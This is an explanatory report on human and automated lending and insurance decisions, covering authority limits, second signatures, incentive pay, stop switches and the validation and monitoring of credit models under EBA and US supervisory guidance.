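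Some of the gap comes from underwriters' incentives. For risky borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, the company required a special exception and a higher interest rate. Human underwriters favoured loans just below that line, and gave them to riskier borrowers at lower rates. Jansen and colleagues found that, just below the line, the software's loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years. Indarte (2021), in a conference discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, noted that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter who keeps a loan just under the threshold to win a deal may already know the risk, so better information alone would not help.

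People did worst on the more complex loans, which is a problem for lenders that send their hardest cases to staff. Complexity here means how hard it is to predict default statistically, not how unusual the facts in the file are. Indarte also asked whether complex loans might be easier to manipulate, in which case the result would again reflect pay rather than limited ability.

The study provides less evidence about noise. After accounting for the recorded features of the loans, the interest rates that people set varied slightly more than the software's, by about 0.06 percentage points. This extra variation could be noise, or underwriters could have used relevant information that the records lack.

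Profit is also a questionable measure of accuracy. The software charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, so part of its advantage came from charging borrowers more. Jansen and colleagues had to estimate profits on loans still running, though the profit gap was about the same (2.8 points) on the roughly 82,000 that had ended. More seriously, the comparison covers only loans that the company made, so it cannot show which underwriter wrongly refused more people. Indarte also wanted to see the characteristics of the refused applicants, as evidence that the assignment was random, and doubted whether the result would hold for small-business loans, where knowing the borrower may matter more.

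An older study, *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009), supports the same conclusion. It examined a car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring and estimated that profit rose by about $1,000 a loan. Scoring helped the company avoid high-risk borrowers and lend more generously to low-risk ones, and the two effects were about equally large. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, adds that profits became more similar across dealerships, as one would expect if scoring replaced local judgements of varying quality. But the company changed its whole lending practice, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

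Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, found that automated lending decisions led to more defaults than human ones after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Two car lenders, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, were more likely to automate a decision once the applicant's credit score passed certain thresholds. Khoei compared nearly 180,000 loans to people just above and just below these thresholds. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. After it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within one year, 9.1 within two years and 14.3 within three.

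The direction of the effect is plausible. Models built on old data could not account for the change in what a furloughed worker's credit score meant, whereas underwriters responded by approving smaller loans over shorter periods. In the terms used above, the pandemic gave the models a sudden shared bias. The size of the effect is harder to believe, since only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a threshold changed the method for only about one loan in twelve, so the calculation turns a small difference in defaults into a large estimate, and would also magnify the effect of anything else that changed at the thresholds. Interest rates on automated loans also rose, which Khoei thinks may explain part of the extra defaults. This doctoral candidate's working paper deserves less weight than the randomised experiment, but it does show why an experiment from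 calm years can't settle which method is better in a crisis.

### A model that reproduces managers' ratings

In *Managers versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) asked whether an algorithm could reproduce credit managers' judgement. At the large American bank they studied, a scorecard gives each business borrower a preliminary rating from 1 (safe) to 15 (risky), and a manager then sets the final one. The managers often changed the rating. Of the loans the scorecard rated 9, they moved more than a third by one or two steps, mostly towards greater risk.

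The data covered 37,449 ratings of 4,414 firms by 328 managers between 2010 and 2018. The researchers trained several models on the firms' accounts, the scorecard's ratings and the bank's assessments of matters such as the quality of a firm's management. The best model, which combined many decision trees, matched the manager's final rating in almost 96% of cases, and in about 95% without the scorecard's rating. A simpler logistic model matched only 53%. Fourteen managers departed from the best model's predictions significantly more than the rest, by about three steps on average.

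As with the copied loan officer above, the match rate measures only imitation. The study deliberately did not assess whether the managers were right, and with only 359 defaults in the data, it could hardly have done so.

A model could predict nearly every rating without knowing who the manager was, which may mean that these managers were far less noisy than Kahneman's underwriters. They started from a common score and chose from 15 ratings, while the underwriters had to name an amount of money. But the bank rated each firm more than eight times on average. If the same manager handled a firm every year, his severity would look like a stable feature of that firm, and a model could learn it from the firm's earlier ratings. Only a test in which several managers rate the same firm independently could distinguish low noise from this effect.

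### Different answers to the same file

A conventional scoring model gives the same file the same score every time unless someone changes the model. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) fitted the same kind of logistic regression twice to records of home-equity credit applications, using about a third more data the second time, and applied both versions to 1,937 other applications. The two versions ranked applicants almost equally well, but 23 decisions changed, all of them close to a cut-off. One applicant went from refusal to referral because the estimated risk fell from 0.558 to 0.549, just below the cut-off of 0.55.

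Generative models can give different answers to the same question without being updated. They produce text piece by piece, normally drawing each piece at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely candidate. Even then, a shared online service may still give different answers because it processes many customers' requests in batches. The size of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic, which can change a word and everything after it.

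In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), both of IBM, ran five models a total of 480 times on financial tasks such as answering questions about banks' annual reports. With temperature at zero, two small models gave word-for-word identical answers every time, while a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 12.5% of runs. Each condition had only 16 runs, so the true figure for the larger model could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. The measure is also very strict because it counts answers as different even if they reach the same conclusion in different words, a distinction that may matter to an auditor but not to an applicant, who cares about the decision.

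Han tested how consistently models make decisions by giving them 32 invented cases on credit, securities trading, money laundering and investment portfolios. When he ran each case five times, a small model at its ordinary settings gave more than one verdict on 13 of the 32. Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, departed from its usual verdict only once in 960 runs. In that run it referred a credit applicant whom it otherwise approved, citing a single missed payment. That is a reasonable ground for referral, so a reviewer who saw only that run would have had no cause for suspicion.

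One deviation in 960 is too few to give a reliable rate, and the cases were short and self-contained. Longer work gives more room for variation. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from 2025 on 300 commercial insurance tasks that required searching databases, consulting guidelines and questioning a simulated underwriter. Success fell by up to 20% when they counted a task as solved only if the model got it right on every repeated run. But another model played the underwriter and its replies could vary, so the tested models did not face exactly the same file each time. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues work for Snorkel AI, which has a commercial interest in AI evaluation. Outside finance, *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) records Claude Opus 5.5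 giving opposite answers to the same question on the same day.

A new release may change a model's decisions more than repeated runs of the same version do. Han compared four versions of Claude Opus released over 185 days and found that the two later versions each differed from the first on about three of the 32 cases, always giving a more cautious verdict. If a bank rents a model from a supplier, its decisions can therefore shift when the supplier updates the model, even if the bank changes nothing.

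A model can be consistent without being accurate. On 32 real credit applications, one of Han's small models at zero temperature produced identical records in every run. It also approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom his earlier logistic model had refused, so its decisions were no help in choosing between applicants. More capable models still make many errors on insurance claims. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. They did worse on medical claims than on any other type. These scores don't measure how claims handlers would do on the same files.

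None of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for scoring, so for now this variation matters mainly where such tools draft loan memoranda or help with claims. A noise audit of a generative model is easy to run, because a bank can submit the same file a hundred times overnight and the model retains nothing between runs unless someone has given it a memory. Taking the most common answer reduces the noise, much as averaging twelve underwriters would, but does not reduce the bias. Letting staff repeat runs freely is riskier. If a model approves a doubtful applicant in one run out of five, an employee who wants the deal and tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval to put in the file.

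## Limits on who may decide what

An employee who reruns a model until it approves her deal bypasses a limit on her authority. Lenders set such limits long before they used models. They restrict what each person may approve, require a colleague's agreement for some decisions, and try to pay and check staff in ways that discourage bad lending. Most of these controls have a counterpart for machines, but some work on people for reasons that don't apply to software.

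### Delegated authority

A bank's board holds the power to lend and passes parts of it down. Delegated authority is the written limit up to which a person or system may decide alone. It usually depends on the amount and on the risk grade, the bank's classification of borrowers from safe to risky. A simple version might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Who decides | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
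|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | £10,000 | £5,000 | none |
| Loan officer | £50,000 | £25,000 | none |
| Senior underwriter | £500,000 | £250,000 | £50,000 |
| Credit committee | £10 million | £5 million | £1 million |

An officer's lending limit should apply to everything the borrower owes the bank. If only the new loan counted, an officer with a £50,000 limit could lend one customer £150,000 in three loans.

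In the European Union, the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, which the EBA lists as in force, apply to banks' credit decisions generally, whether made by staff or software. *Credit Decision Making*, a page in the online reference work Open Risk Manual, reproduces the passage on authority, under which banks should set out the powers and limits of each decision-maker "and of any automated models". When banks delegate to staff, they should consider the size and complexity of the loans and the borrowers' risk, and make sure that the employee has enough training, expertise and seniority. Where relevant, they should also set a time limit on the authority.

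For software, the nearest equivalent to seniority is a permitted-use limit, which names the products, customers and decisions for which the bank has evidence that the system works. A scorecard built from car loans to employees would not be permitted for mortgages or loans to the self-employed. In Legal 500's scenario, a tool that began by copying accounts into a template ended up influencing risk ratings. Under a permitted-use limit, someone would have had to approve each new use.

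The EBA's draft also proposed limiting how many loans one person could approve. Banks objected that this would delay customers and had little to do with an employee's competence. In its published replies to the consultation, the EBA (2020) accepted that such a limit might not be feasible and relied on size and time instead. That seems reasonable for people, but a limit on volume makes more sense for software. An officer who approves 200 loans a year of at most £50,000 each can lend no more than £10 million a year. A system with a £10,000 limit that approves 500 loans a day could lend as much in two days. A bank can also cap the system's daily total and require an employee to authorise any lending above it.

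The bank's payment software should reject any amount above an AI agent's limit, whatever the agent's output. An officer can read and remember her limit, but an agent may misinterpret one that appears only in its instructions.

Limits on amounts also tempt people to stay just below them, as the underwriters at the American car lender did with loans near 125% of the car's value. Even with a scoring model, the salesperson who types in the amount might split a loan to avoid a referral.

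### Guidelines and exceptions

Underwriting guidelines describe the loans a lender wants, for example by setting a minimum income or a maximum loan relative to the value of a house. An exception is a loan that staff approve even though it breaks a guideline. The officer records which guideline the loan breaks, what makes up for it, such as a large deposit, and who approved the loan.

These records let a manager see patterns that no single file would show. If one branch makes most of the exceptions, its staff may be ignoring the policy. If loans made as exceptions to the income rule default no more often than other loans, the rule may be too strict.

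Banks told the EBA that a special approval process for every exception would be excessive, since many exceptions add no risk. The EBA replied that banks may set the level of risk at which the process applies, and may also choose not to allow exceptions.

Software that applies a fixed rule makes no exceptions, so the bank has to tell it when to hand over a case. It can force a referral when documents are missing, when the score is near a cut-off, or when the applicant differs greatly from those in the training data. (An employee who then overrides the score is making an exception too, which a later section covers.)

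This arrangement misses one kind of problem. An officer generally knows when she is departing from policy, but a model can drift from its purpose without breaking any written rule. Suppose restaurants repaid their loans well in the years the training data cover. The model may approve so many restaurant loans that the bank becomes dependent on one trade, even though each loan meets every guideline. Only a limit on the bank's total lending to restaurants would prevent this.

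### The second signature

Under the "four eyes" principle, two people must agree before a loan goes ahead. It works best when the person who brings in the customer cannot give the final approval. The EBA lets banks decide which loans need a second opinion and who should give it, depending on the loan's size and the borrower's risk. Banks responding to the consultation said that in several European countries one vote is enough for low-risk loans.

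According to Open Risk Manual's *Objectivity and impartiality in credit decision-making*, the EBA guidelines exclude from credit decisions anyone with a personal relationship with the borrower, a financial or other interest in the borrower, or undue political influence. Small rural banks had objected that everyone in the countryside knows everyone else.

The best evidence for requiring a second person's approval comes from *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), a study of 75,000 mortgage applications. The bank required a risk manager's approval when an application's recorded data put it above a risk threshold, and it changed that threshold during the study period. Applicants just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a sharp difference in their default rates probably comes from the extra approval. Berg compared these two groups, and also compared loans from before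 and after the threshold changed. He concluded from both comparisons that a risk manager's involvement reduced default rates by more than half.

According to Berg's 2014 working paper, the bank was a major European one and the applications date from 2008 to 2011. The bank's loan officers had incentives to lend more, and its risk managers had incentives to limit risk. One bank in the years around a financial crisis is a narrow basis for a general figure, and the estimate applies most directly to applications near the threshold. A lower default rate also doesn't show how many sound borrowers the bank turned away to achieve it.

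In slides on the study, Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the official who argues against making someone a saint. The advocate knows no more than the others but has different incentives, and he rarely has to block a candidate, because his presence makes the others act properly. If the comparison holds, a bank cannot judge its second signatories by how many loans they refuse.

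A bank can check one model with another, but the second should have different data or a different task, such as looking for signs that a payslip is false. Even then, the check lacks the deterrent effect Berg describes. A loan officer may prepare a more careful proposal because he expects a challenge, but a scorecard calculates the same number whether or not anyone will check it. A second check on a scorecard is therefore worth its cost only if it catches errors or makes the developers or the staff who enter the data more careful.

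### Credit committees

The EBA doesn't require credit committees, but a bank that has them should specify how they vote. If the head of risk has a veto, the bank should consider giving other risk staff a veto over certain decisions, so that someone can exercise it at every level below the board.

The voting rule changes the balance between wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Suppose each of a committee's three members independently has a 20% chance of supporting a bad loan and a 10% chance of opposing a good one. By majority vote, the committee approves about 10% of bad loans and refuses about 3% of good ones. If approval must be unanimous, the committee approves fewer than 1% of bad loans but refuses 27% of good ones. Both rules offer less protection if the members rely on the same flawed memorandum.

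Committees can also fail to decide. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, studied this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans to small businesses averaged less than $1,300. Its borrowers had no audited accounts, so a loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime. A committee including the officer and the branch manager then discussed the application. If they couldn't agree, they referred the application to a regional manager or sent the officer out for more information, both of which cost the bank money.

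BancaMia had developed a credit score, and the researchers tested it for four months in eight branches. They randomly divided the applications into three groups:

- The committee decided as usual, without the score.
- The committee saw the score while it discussed the application.
- The committee made a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards, and could then revise it.

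With the score, committees spent more time on each application, and the share they left undecided fell by over 40%. In the third group, about 75% of the improvement came before the committee saw the score, and committees almost never changed their minds after seeing it. The score used only information already in the file, and nobody's pay depended on it. Committee members seem to have worked harder because they knew a score was about to appear beside their judgement. Paravisini and Schoar suggest that members may have worried about their reputations, but they could not establish the exact reason.

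By the fourth month, committees had also improved on applications without a score, so the experiment may understate the effect. The researchers compared these branches with similar ones elsewhere and found fewer defaults and higher profits on loans, while the number of loans stayed about the same. This comparison is weaker because nobody assigned the branches at random. The committees also refused very few applications, so the experiment is better evidence about indecision than about wrongful refusals. Corporate credit committees may behave differently.

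A model can improve human decisions without having authority to make any. BancaMia's score could not block a loan, so it differed from a rule requiring software to also approve each loan. The prospect of committee review does not improve a scorecard's results in a similar way.

### Pay

Pay can undermine all these limits if it rewards staff for approving bad loans. Suppose an officer receives r for each loan repaid and loses k for each default. If she considers only money, the bank's break-even formula applies to her too, and she gains on average from approving anyone whose default risk is below r / (r + k). To match the bank's 13% threshold in the earlier example, the penalty must be nearly seven times the reward (4,800 / 700). If she received £20 for a good loan, she would lose about £137 for a bad one. With no penalty, she would approve anyone with any chance of repaying. On a large business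 loan, the matching penalty could be more than the bank could collect from an employee.

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested how pay affects lending decisions. They hired experienced loan officers in India to assess real loan applications and randomly varied the officers' pay schemes. The officers made 14,675 decisions on applications worth about $88 million in total. One scheme paid for every approved loan, whatever happened to it. The baseline scheme paid modestly for approved loans that performed well. The third paid more for loans that performed well and penalised defaults.

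Officers under the third scheme examined applications more thoroughly and caught more bad loans. Profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan size compared with the baseline, while lending fell only slightly. Paying officers by volume reduced profit by up to 5% of the median loan size. Officers paid this way still did not approve everyone, which suggests that they also cared about their careers or reputations.

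They also rated applicants up to 0.3 standard deviations safer than they otherwise would have. This is a problem for a bank that bases authority limits on risk grades, because an officer who inflates a grade also increases her own authority. The resulting loans may look safer on paper than those of a more careful colleague.

When Cole and colleagues tested deferred pay, a common remedy, by delaying bonuses for three months, officers put 5% to 14% less effort into examining applications, though the delay also reduced the harm done by paying for volume. The officers worked in a laboratory and never met the applicants, so the experiment doesn't cover staff who find customers or gather information in person. But Cole and colleagues cite earlier evidence from an American bank, where paying for volume also led to riskier lending and worse loan performance.

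The EBA expects banks to link variable pay to the quality of credit. Banks objected that it is hard to tie an annual bonus to a 30-year mortgage, and that after the first 12 months the economy affects a loan's quality more than the loan officer does. In response, the EBA dropped its reference to long-term quality.

A model's objective and training data influence its decisions much as pay influences a loan officer's. If developers train it to maximise the number of customers who accept a loan, the effect is similar to paying an officer on commission. If they count only defaults in the first year, the model does not account for loans that go bad in the second, just as an officer may disregard defaults that occur after she has received her bonus.

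The developers have an easier job than the people who design bonuses in one respect, because they can give a £4,800 loss its full weight without taking anything out of an employee's wages. But a model has no career or conscience to restrain it when the objective is wrong. The officers on volume pay in India still refused some applicants, and nothing would lead a model with the same objective to do that.

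A model also does not remove the incentives of the people who use it. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* describes a bank where loan officers widely manipulated the information that went into its rating model. Low-performing officers did this more towards the end of the year. The manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. A bank that separates sales from approval therefore has to separate sales from data entry as well. It can also record every time the model is rerun on an application, require evidence for changes to key figures, and refer for review any case in which an applicant's stated income rises after a refusal.

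### Car dealers' mark-ups

In the United States, a car buyer who needs a loan often arranges it through the dealer. The lender assesses her credit and tells the dealer the lowest interest rate it will accept, known as the buy rate. The dealer may then, at its discretion, offer her a higher rate, up to the lender's cap, and keep much of the difference.

If a dealer raises the rate on a five-year, $20,000 loan from 6% to 8%, the buyer pays about $1,130 more. Since the buy rate already reflects her credit risk, the mark-up depends largely on the dealer's bargaining and her knowledge of other offers. The dealer typically doesn't have to record a reason or obtain a second signature, and earns more by charging more. The lender's controls on its own staff don't cover this decision because the dealer makes it.

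In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice alleged that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers paid higher mark-ups than white borrowers on loans from Ally, a large car lender. Ally settled for $98 million. Car lenders don't generally record race, so the agencies estimated it from names and addresses, a method the industry disputed. Congress overturned the Bureau's guidance on mark-ups in 2018, and the argument about the size of the differences continued.

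A lender could pay dealers a flat fee for each loan instead of letting them mark up the interest rate, or allow different rates only for listed reasons that the dealer must document. A cap alone is also not enough if software sets the mark-up, because a pricing model designed to maximise the dealer's income would set higher mark-ups for the customers least likely to shop around, as a salesperson might.

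### Reviewing a sample of files

A manager or the risk function can reread some finished files to check whether the officer verified the applicant's income, followed the guidelines and recorded any exceptions. The sample should include refusals, which never show up in the default figures.

Small samples often miss serious errors. If 10 of an officer's 200 files contain one and a reviewer reads 20 at random, he has about a one-in-three chance of finding none of them. Reviewers therefore also pick some files deliberately, such as those just below a limit or those from the last week before bonuses.

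Reviewers can rerun every file through a model to confirm that it applied its formula correctly, but this doesn't show whether an applicant's payslip was genuine. A person still has to read a sample of the original documents, ideally before seeing the model's answer. The sample also helps reviewers find wider problems, because one unfair refusal by a model is a reason to look for every similar applicant, while one by an officer may be an isolated mistake.

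### Insurers and their agents

Insurers use similar limits. A claims handler might settle claims of up to £5,000 alone, while a team leader handles those up to £25,000 and larger ones go to a specialist. The limit should apply to the claim's expected final cost, because an injury claim that begins with a £500 medical bill may grow for years. Underwriters have to refer unusual risks, such as a house with a thatched roof or a factory that stores chemicals, even when the sum is within their authority.

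Software can have different limits for paying and refusing claims. An insurer might let it pay claims of up to £1,000 but never refuse one, since wrongful refusals usually do more harm than wrongful payments. Fraudsters may discover the limit and submit claims for £990. To counter this, the insurer can refer a random share of small claims to staff and limit how much the system pays to any one customer or repairer.

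Many insurers let outside firms accept risks for them. These firms are called managing general agents, or coverholders in the Lloyd's of London market. A binding authority agreement sets out which risks the agent may accept, the largest sum it may insure, the total premium it may write and whether it may settle claims. The agent sends the insurer regular lists of policies and claims, and the insurer audits a sample of files.

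An agent on commission is like a loan officer paid by volume, because the agent earns money from each sale while the insurer bears most of the losses. Some contracts therefore tie part of the commission to the profit from the policies. If the agent prices policies with its own model, the insurer has also delegated authority to software it may never have examined. The contract should list the models the agent may use and require the insurer's consent to changes, as a bank's contract should when it rents a model from a supplier.

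### Stopping a system

A bank can withdraw an officer's authority the same day if her files look suspicious. It can similarly use a stop switch to halt software's decisions and send new cases to staff. Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model* reproduces the EBA's requirement that banks using automated models have overrides, escalation procedures and quantitative limits. Breaching a limit can trigger the switch, for example if approvals double within a day or early missed payments exceed a set level.

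The bank should name the people who may use the switch, and at least one of them should have no sales target. They may need to act before any limit trips. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, news that people were losing their incomes came months before defaults could have tripped a limit.

Stopping a model disrupts more than suspending one officer does. If a bank suspends one of 50 officers, the other 49 can share her cases. If it stops a model that decides 500 applications a day, and each application takes half an hour to read, the bank needs about 250 hours of underwriters' time every day. A bank without enough underwriters could instead narrow the model's authority, by lowering its loan limit or letting it decide only the safest cases. The remaining applicants would have to wait for an underwriter.

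## Validating and monitoring decision models

A bank can stop a failing model in time only if someone is measuring how well it works. In validation, people independent of the developers check that a model works for its intended use and find out where it fails. Monitoring repeats some of those checks for as long as the bank uses the model. The fullest official account of both is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. The agencies replaced it with a much shorter text in April 2026, but the 2011 guidance still describes the work better.

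### The life of a scorecard

When a bank wants a new scorecard for car loans, it enters the model in its inventory, a list of every model it is developing, is using or has recently retired. The entry records what the model is for, where its data come from, who built it, who will check it and when the next check is due. One team should keep the list for the whole bank, because several models may depend on the same data and go wrong together.

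The developers write down the model's purpose, for example to estimate the probability that an employed applicant for a car loan of up to £15,000 will fall three payments behind within a year. A purpose such as "assessing credit risk" would be too vague to test the model against, and would make limits on the model's permitted uses hard to enforce.

Developers fit the model to old loans and test it on others they held back. Loans from a later period provide a harder and more informative test, since the model will be used on future applicants. Developers also check how the model responds to extreme inputs and small changes. If an extra £10 of monthly income moves an applicant's estimated risk from 9% to 5%, the model is probably unstable.

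The model then goes to independent validators, who did not build it, will not use it and gain nothing from its approval. They check whether the loans used to build it resemble the ones the bank makes now, repeat the important tests, and compare its results with those of another model, such as a credit bureau's scoring model. Close agreement between the two is mildly reassuring, but both could have the same fault.

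Validation doesn't help if managers can ignore the validators. Effective challenge is the industry's term for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggest judging validators' influence by whether their work has led to changes in models or their use. This test is sensible, but it can miss some of their influence, because developers who expect a hard review may correct their mistakes beforehand. Judging a second signatory by how many loans he refuses has the same weakness. The agencies trust a model's users less as critics, because users seldom challenge results that favour them. A sales manager, for example, is more likely to complain about a scorecard that refuses too many customers than about one that approves too many.

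The risk function can now approve the model, approve it with limits or reject it. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before full validation is complete, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) allows this and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

Once the scorecard is live, staff monitor it and developers revise it. Before a new version replaces the old one, the bank should compare the forecasts of both with what borrowers later did. It should also count the decisions that would change, as Han did with his home-equity model, and have somebody read the files for those decisions. When the bank retires the scorecard, it needs to make sure no other model still uses the score as an input. It should also keep a working copy, since refused applicants may complain later and the loans will run for years.

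A bank that buys a model from a supplier may never see the code. It then has to rely more on varying the inputs, comparing the outputs with those of other models, and tracking its own borrowers' outcomes. It also needs a plan in case the supplier goes out of business.

### Ranking and calibration

A credit model has to rank applicants correctly and give accurate probabilities. It can do either without the other, so validators test the two separately.

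In statistics, discrimination means a model's ability to rank bad risks above good ones, and has nothing to do with unfair treatment. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose two borrowers defaulted, with estimates of 12% and 5%, and four repaid, with estimates of 2%, 3%, 6% and 9%. That makes eight pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter at 12% is above all four repayers and the one at 5% is above two, so the model ranks six of the eight pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

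(The name comes from a graph. For every possible cut-off, it plots the share of defaulters whom the bank would refuse against the share of good borrowers whom it would refuse along with them. The AUC is the area under that line.)

Only the order of the estimates affects the AUC. If a programming error halved every estimate in the example, the AUC would still be 0.75, but a bank that refuses applicants above 13% would start approving people whose true risk is as high as 26%. Using the earlier figures of £700 gained on a good loan and £4,800 lost on a bad one, the bank would lose an average of about £730 on each applicant with a 26% risk. The AUC also rises when a model gets better at ranking applicants who are far from the cut-off, even though this changes no decisions.

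Calibration is the match between estimated probabilities and actual default rates. Of 1,000 loans with an estimated risk of 4%, about 40 should default, and chance alone would usually produce between 28 and 52. If 60 default, the estimates are probably too low. But this range assumes that borrowers default independently, and in a recession many lose their jobs at the same time, so the validator would want to know whether defaults also rose at other lenders. Calibration alone also isn't enough, because a model that gives every applicant the average risk of 4% is calibrated overall but useless for deciding who gets a loan.

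Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build it. The length of the period has to match the forecast, so a model that predicts default within a year needs at least a year of repayment data. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore recommended adding early-warning measures that start soon after launch. For example, a lender might count borrowers who miss their first payment. When defaults fall outside the expected range, the validator has to work out whether the cause is a missing important factor, an error in how the model combines its factors, or chance.

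### Has the population changed?

While they wait for repayments, banks can at least check whether today's applicants look like the ones on whom the developers built the model. The standard measure is the population stability index. The bank sorts applicants into score bands and compares the share in each band now with the share at development:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

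Suppose the shares move from 20/50/30 per cent to 30/50/20:

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Medium risk | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low risk | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift. This bank would therefore take no action, even though the share of applicants in the high-risk band has risen by half. If it refuses everyone in that band, it now refuses 50% more applicants.

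The index also doesn't show whether applicants have become riskier or safer. If applicants had instead become safer by the same amount, moving from 30/50/20 to 20/50/30, it would again be 0.08. The index varies more by chance when there are few applicants. With only 50 a month, it would reach 0.08 or higher by chance in roughly one month in eight. Changes among applicants can also cancel out. If a new broker sends in people who are younger but better paid, the scores may look the same as before, so banks often calculate the index for individual inputs as well.

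The index's most serious limitation is that it contains no information about repayment. If every borrower's risk doubles while the scores stay the same, the index is zero. Something similar happened with furloughed workers' scores during the pandemic.

### Applicants who never got a loan

Tests of ranking and calibration require data on who repaid, which a lender has only for the applicants it approved. Researchers call this gap selective labels.

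Lenders see repayment outcomes only for the applicants they approve, and they don't approve applicants at random. Suppose 100 applicants have the same poor score and 30 of them would default if approved. An underwriter talks to them, approves the 40 with convincing explanations and turns down the rest. Four of the 40 default. The bank's records now show a 10% default rate for this score, which is below the bank's 13% limit for approval. If developers train a model on these records and it replaces the underwriter, it will approve all 100, and 30 will default. Testing the model on past loans would not have revealed the problem, because those records contain only the 40 people the underwriter chose.

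A bank never learns which of the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects all taxi drivers will keep rejecting them.

Developers often try to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and adding the estimates to the data. The simplest version assumes that they would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same score. In the example, this gives a default rate of 10% for the 60 people the underwriter turned down, but the true rate is 43% (26 of 60). A developer could assume that refused applicants are twice as risky, but the bank's data doesn't show whether that is right. Credit bureau records are better evidence, since some refused applicants will have borrowed elsewhere. However, those applicants may not be typical of the rest, and the other lender's interest rate or loan size may have affected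 whether they repaid.

A bank can get direct evidence of how refused applicants would repay by approving a small random sample of them. If a quarter default, each loan costs the bank £675 on average, so 400 loans cost £270,000. A sample of that size would measure the group's default rate to within about four percentage points. Sampling only applicants just beyond the cut-off, with a default rate of perhaps 15%, cuts the cost to £125 a loan, but the bank then learns nothing about the people its model rates as very bad risks. The experiment also harms some borrowers. In the broader sample, about 100 of the 400 would default and damage their credit records, on loans that the bank expected to go badly, though smaller loans would limit the harm.

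Where loan officers differ in strictness, a bank can assign applications to them at random and estimate the default rate of applicants whom only the lenient officers would approve. This doesn't require making any loans that every officer would refuse. Suppose a strict officer approves 60 of every 100 applicants and 5% of those borrowers default, for 3 defaults. A lenient officer approves 80, and 7% default, for 5.6 defaults. The lenient officer's extra 20 loans therefore account for 2.6 extra defaults, a rate of 13%, which is roughly break-even by the bank's own formula. The calculation assumes that the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one approved. It doesn't estimate the default rate among the 20 applicants both would refuse.

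Insurers have a similar problem with fraud. If investigators look only at claims a model has flagged, any type of fraud the model misses will be absent from the data for the next version. Investigating a small random sample of unflagged claims would help detect it.

### The American guidance of 2011 and 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew the 2011 guidance and issued the revised text, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. The main differences are these:

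| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in scope | All supervised banks, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method for producing estimates, including one that uses expert judgement | Only a "complex" quantitative method; not fixed rules or simple spreadsheet sums |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
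| Independence | Validators with no stake in the result; separate reporting lines can help | Enough independence for objectivity; rigour matters more than organisation |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Ignoring the guidance | No statement | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

According to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies cut the detailed advice on testing old and new versions in parallel, using early-warning measures, analyzing overrides and benchmarking against other models. With its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models.

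Banks below the $30 billion threshold may still find the guidance relevant if they use many complex models or go beyond traditional community banking. Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion, but the 2011 text contains no such figure. The San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) described the 2011 guidance as applying to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, adjusted for size and complexity.

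The 2011 text was also formally only guidance, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. The statement on supervisory criticism is therefore a real change. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices.

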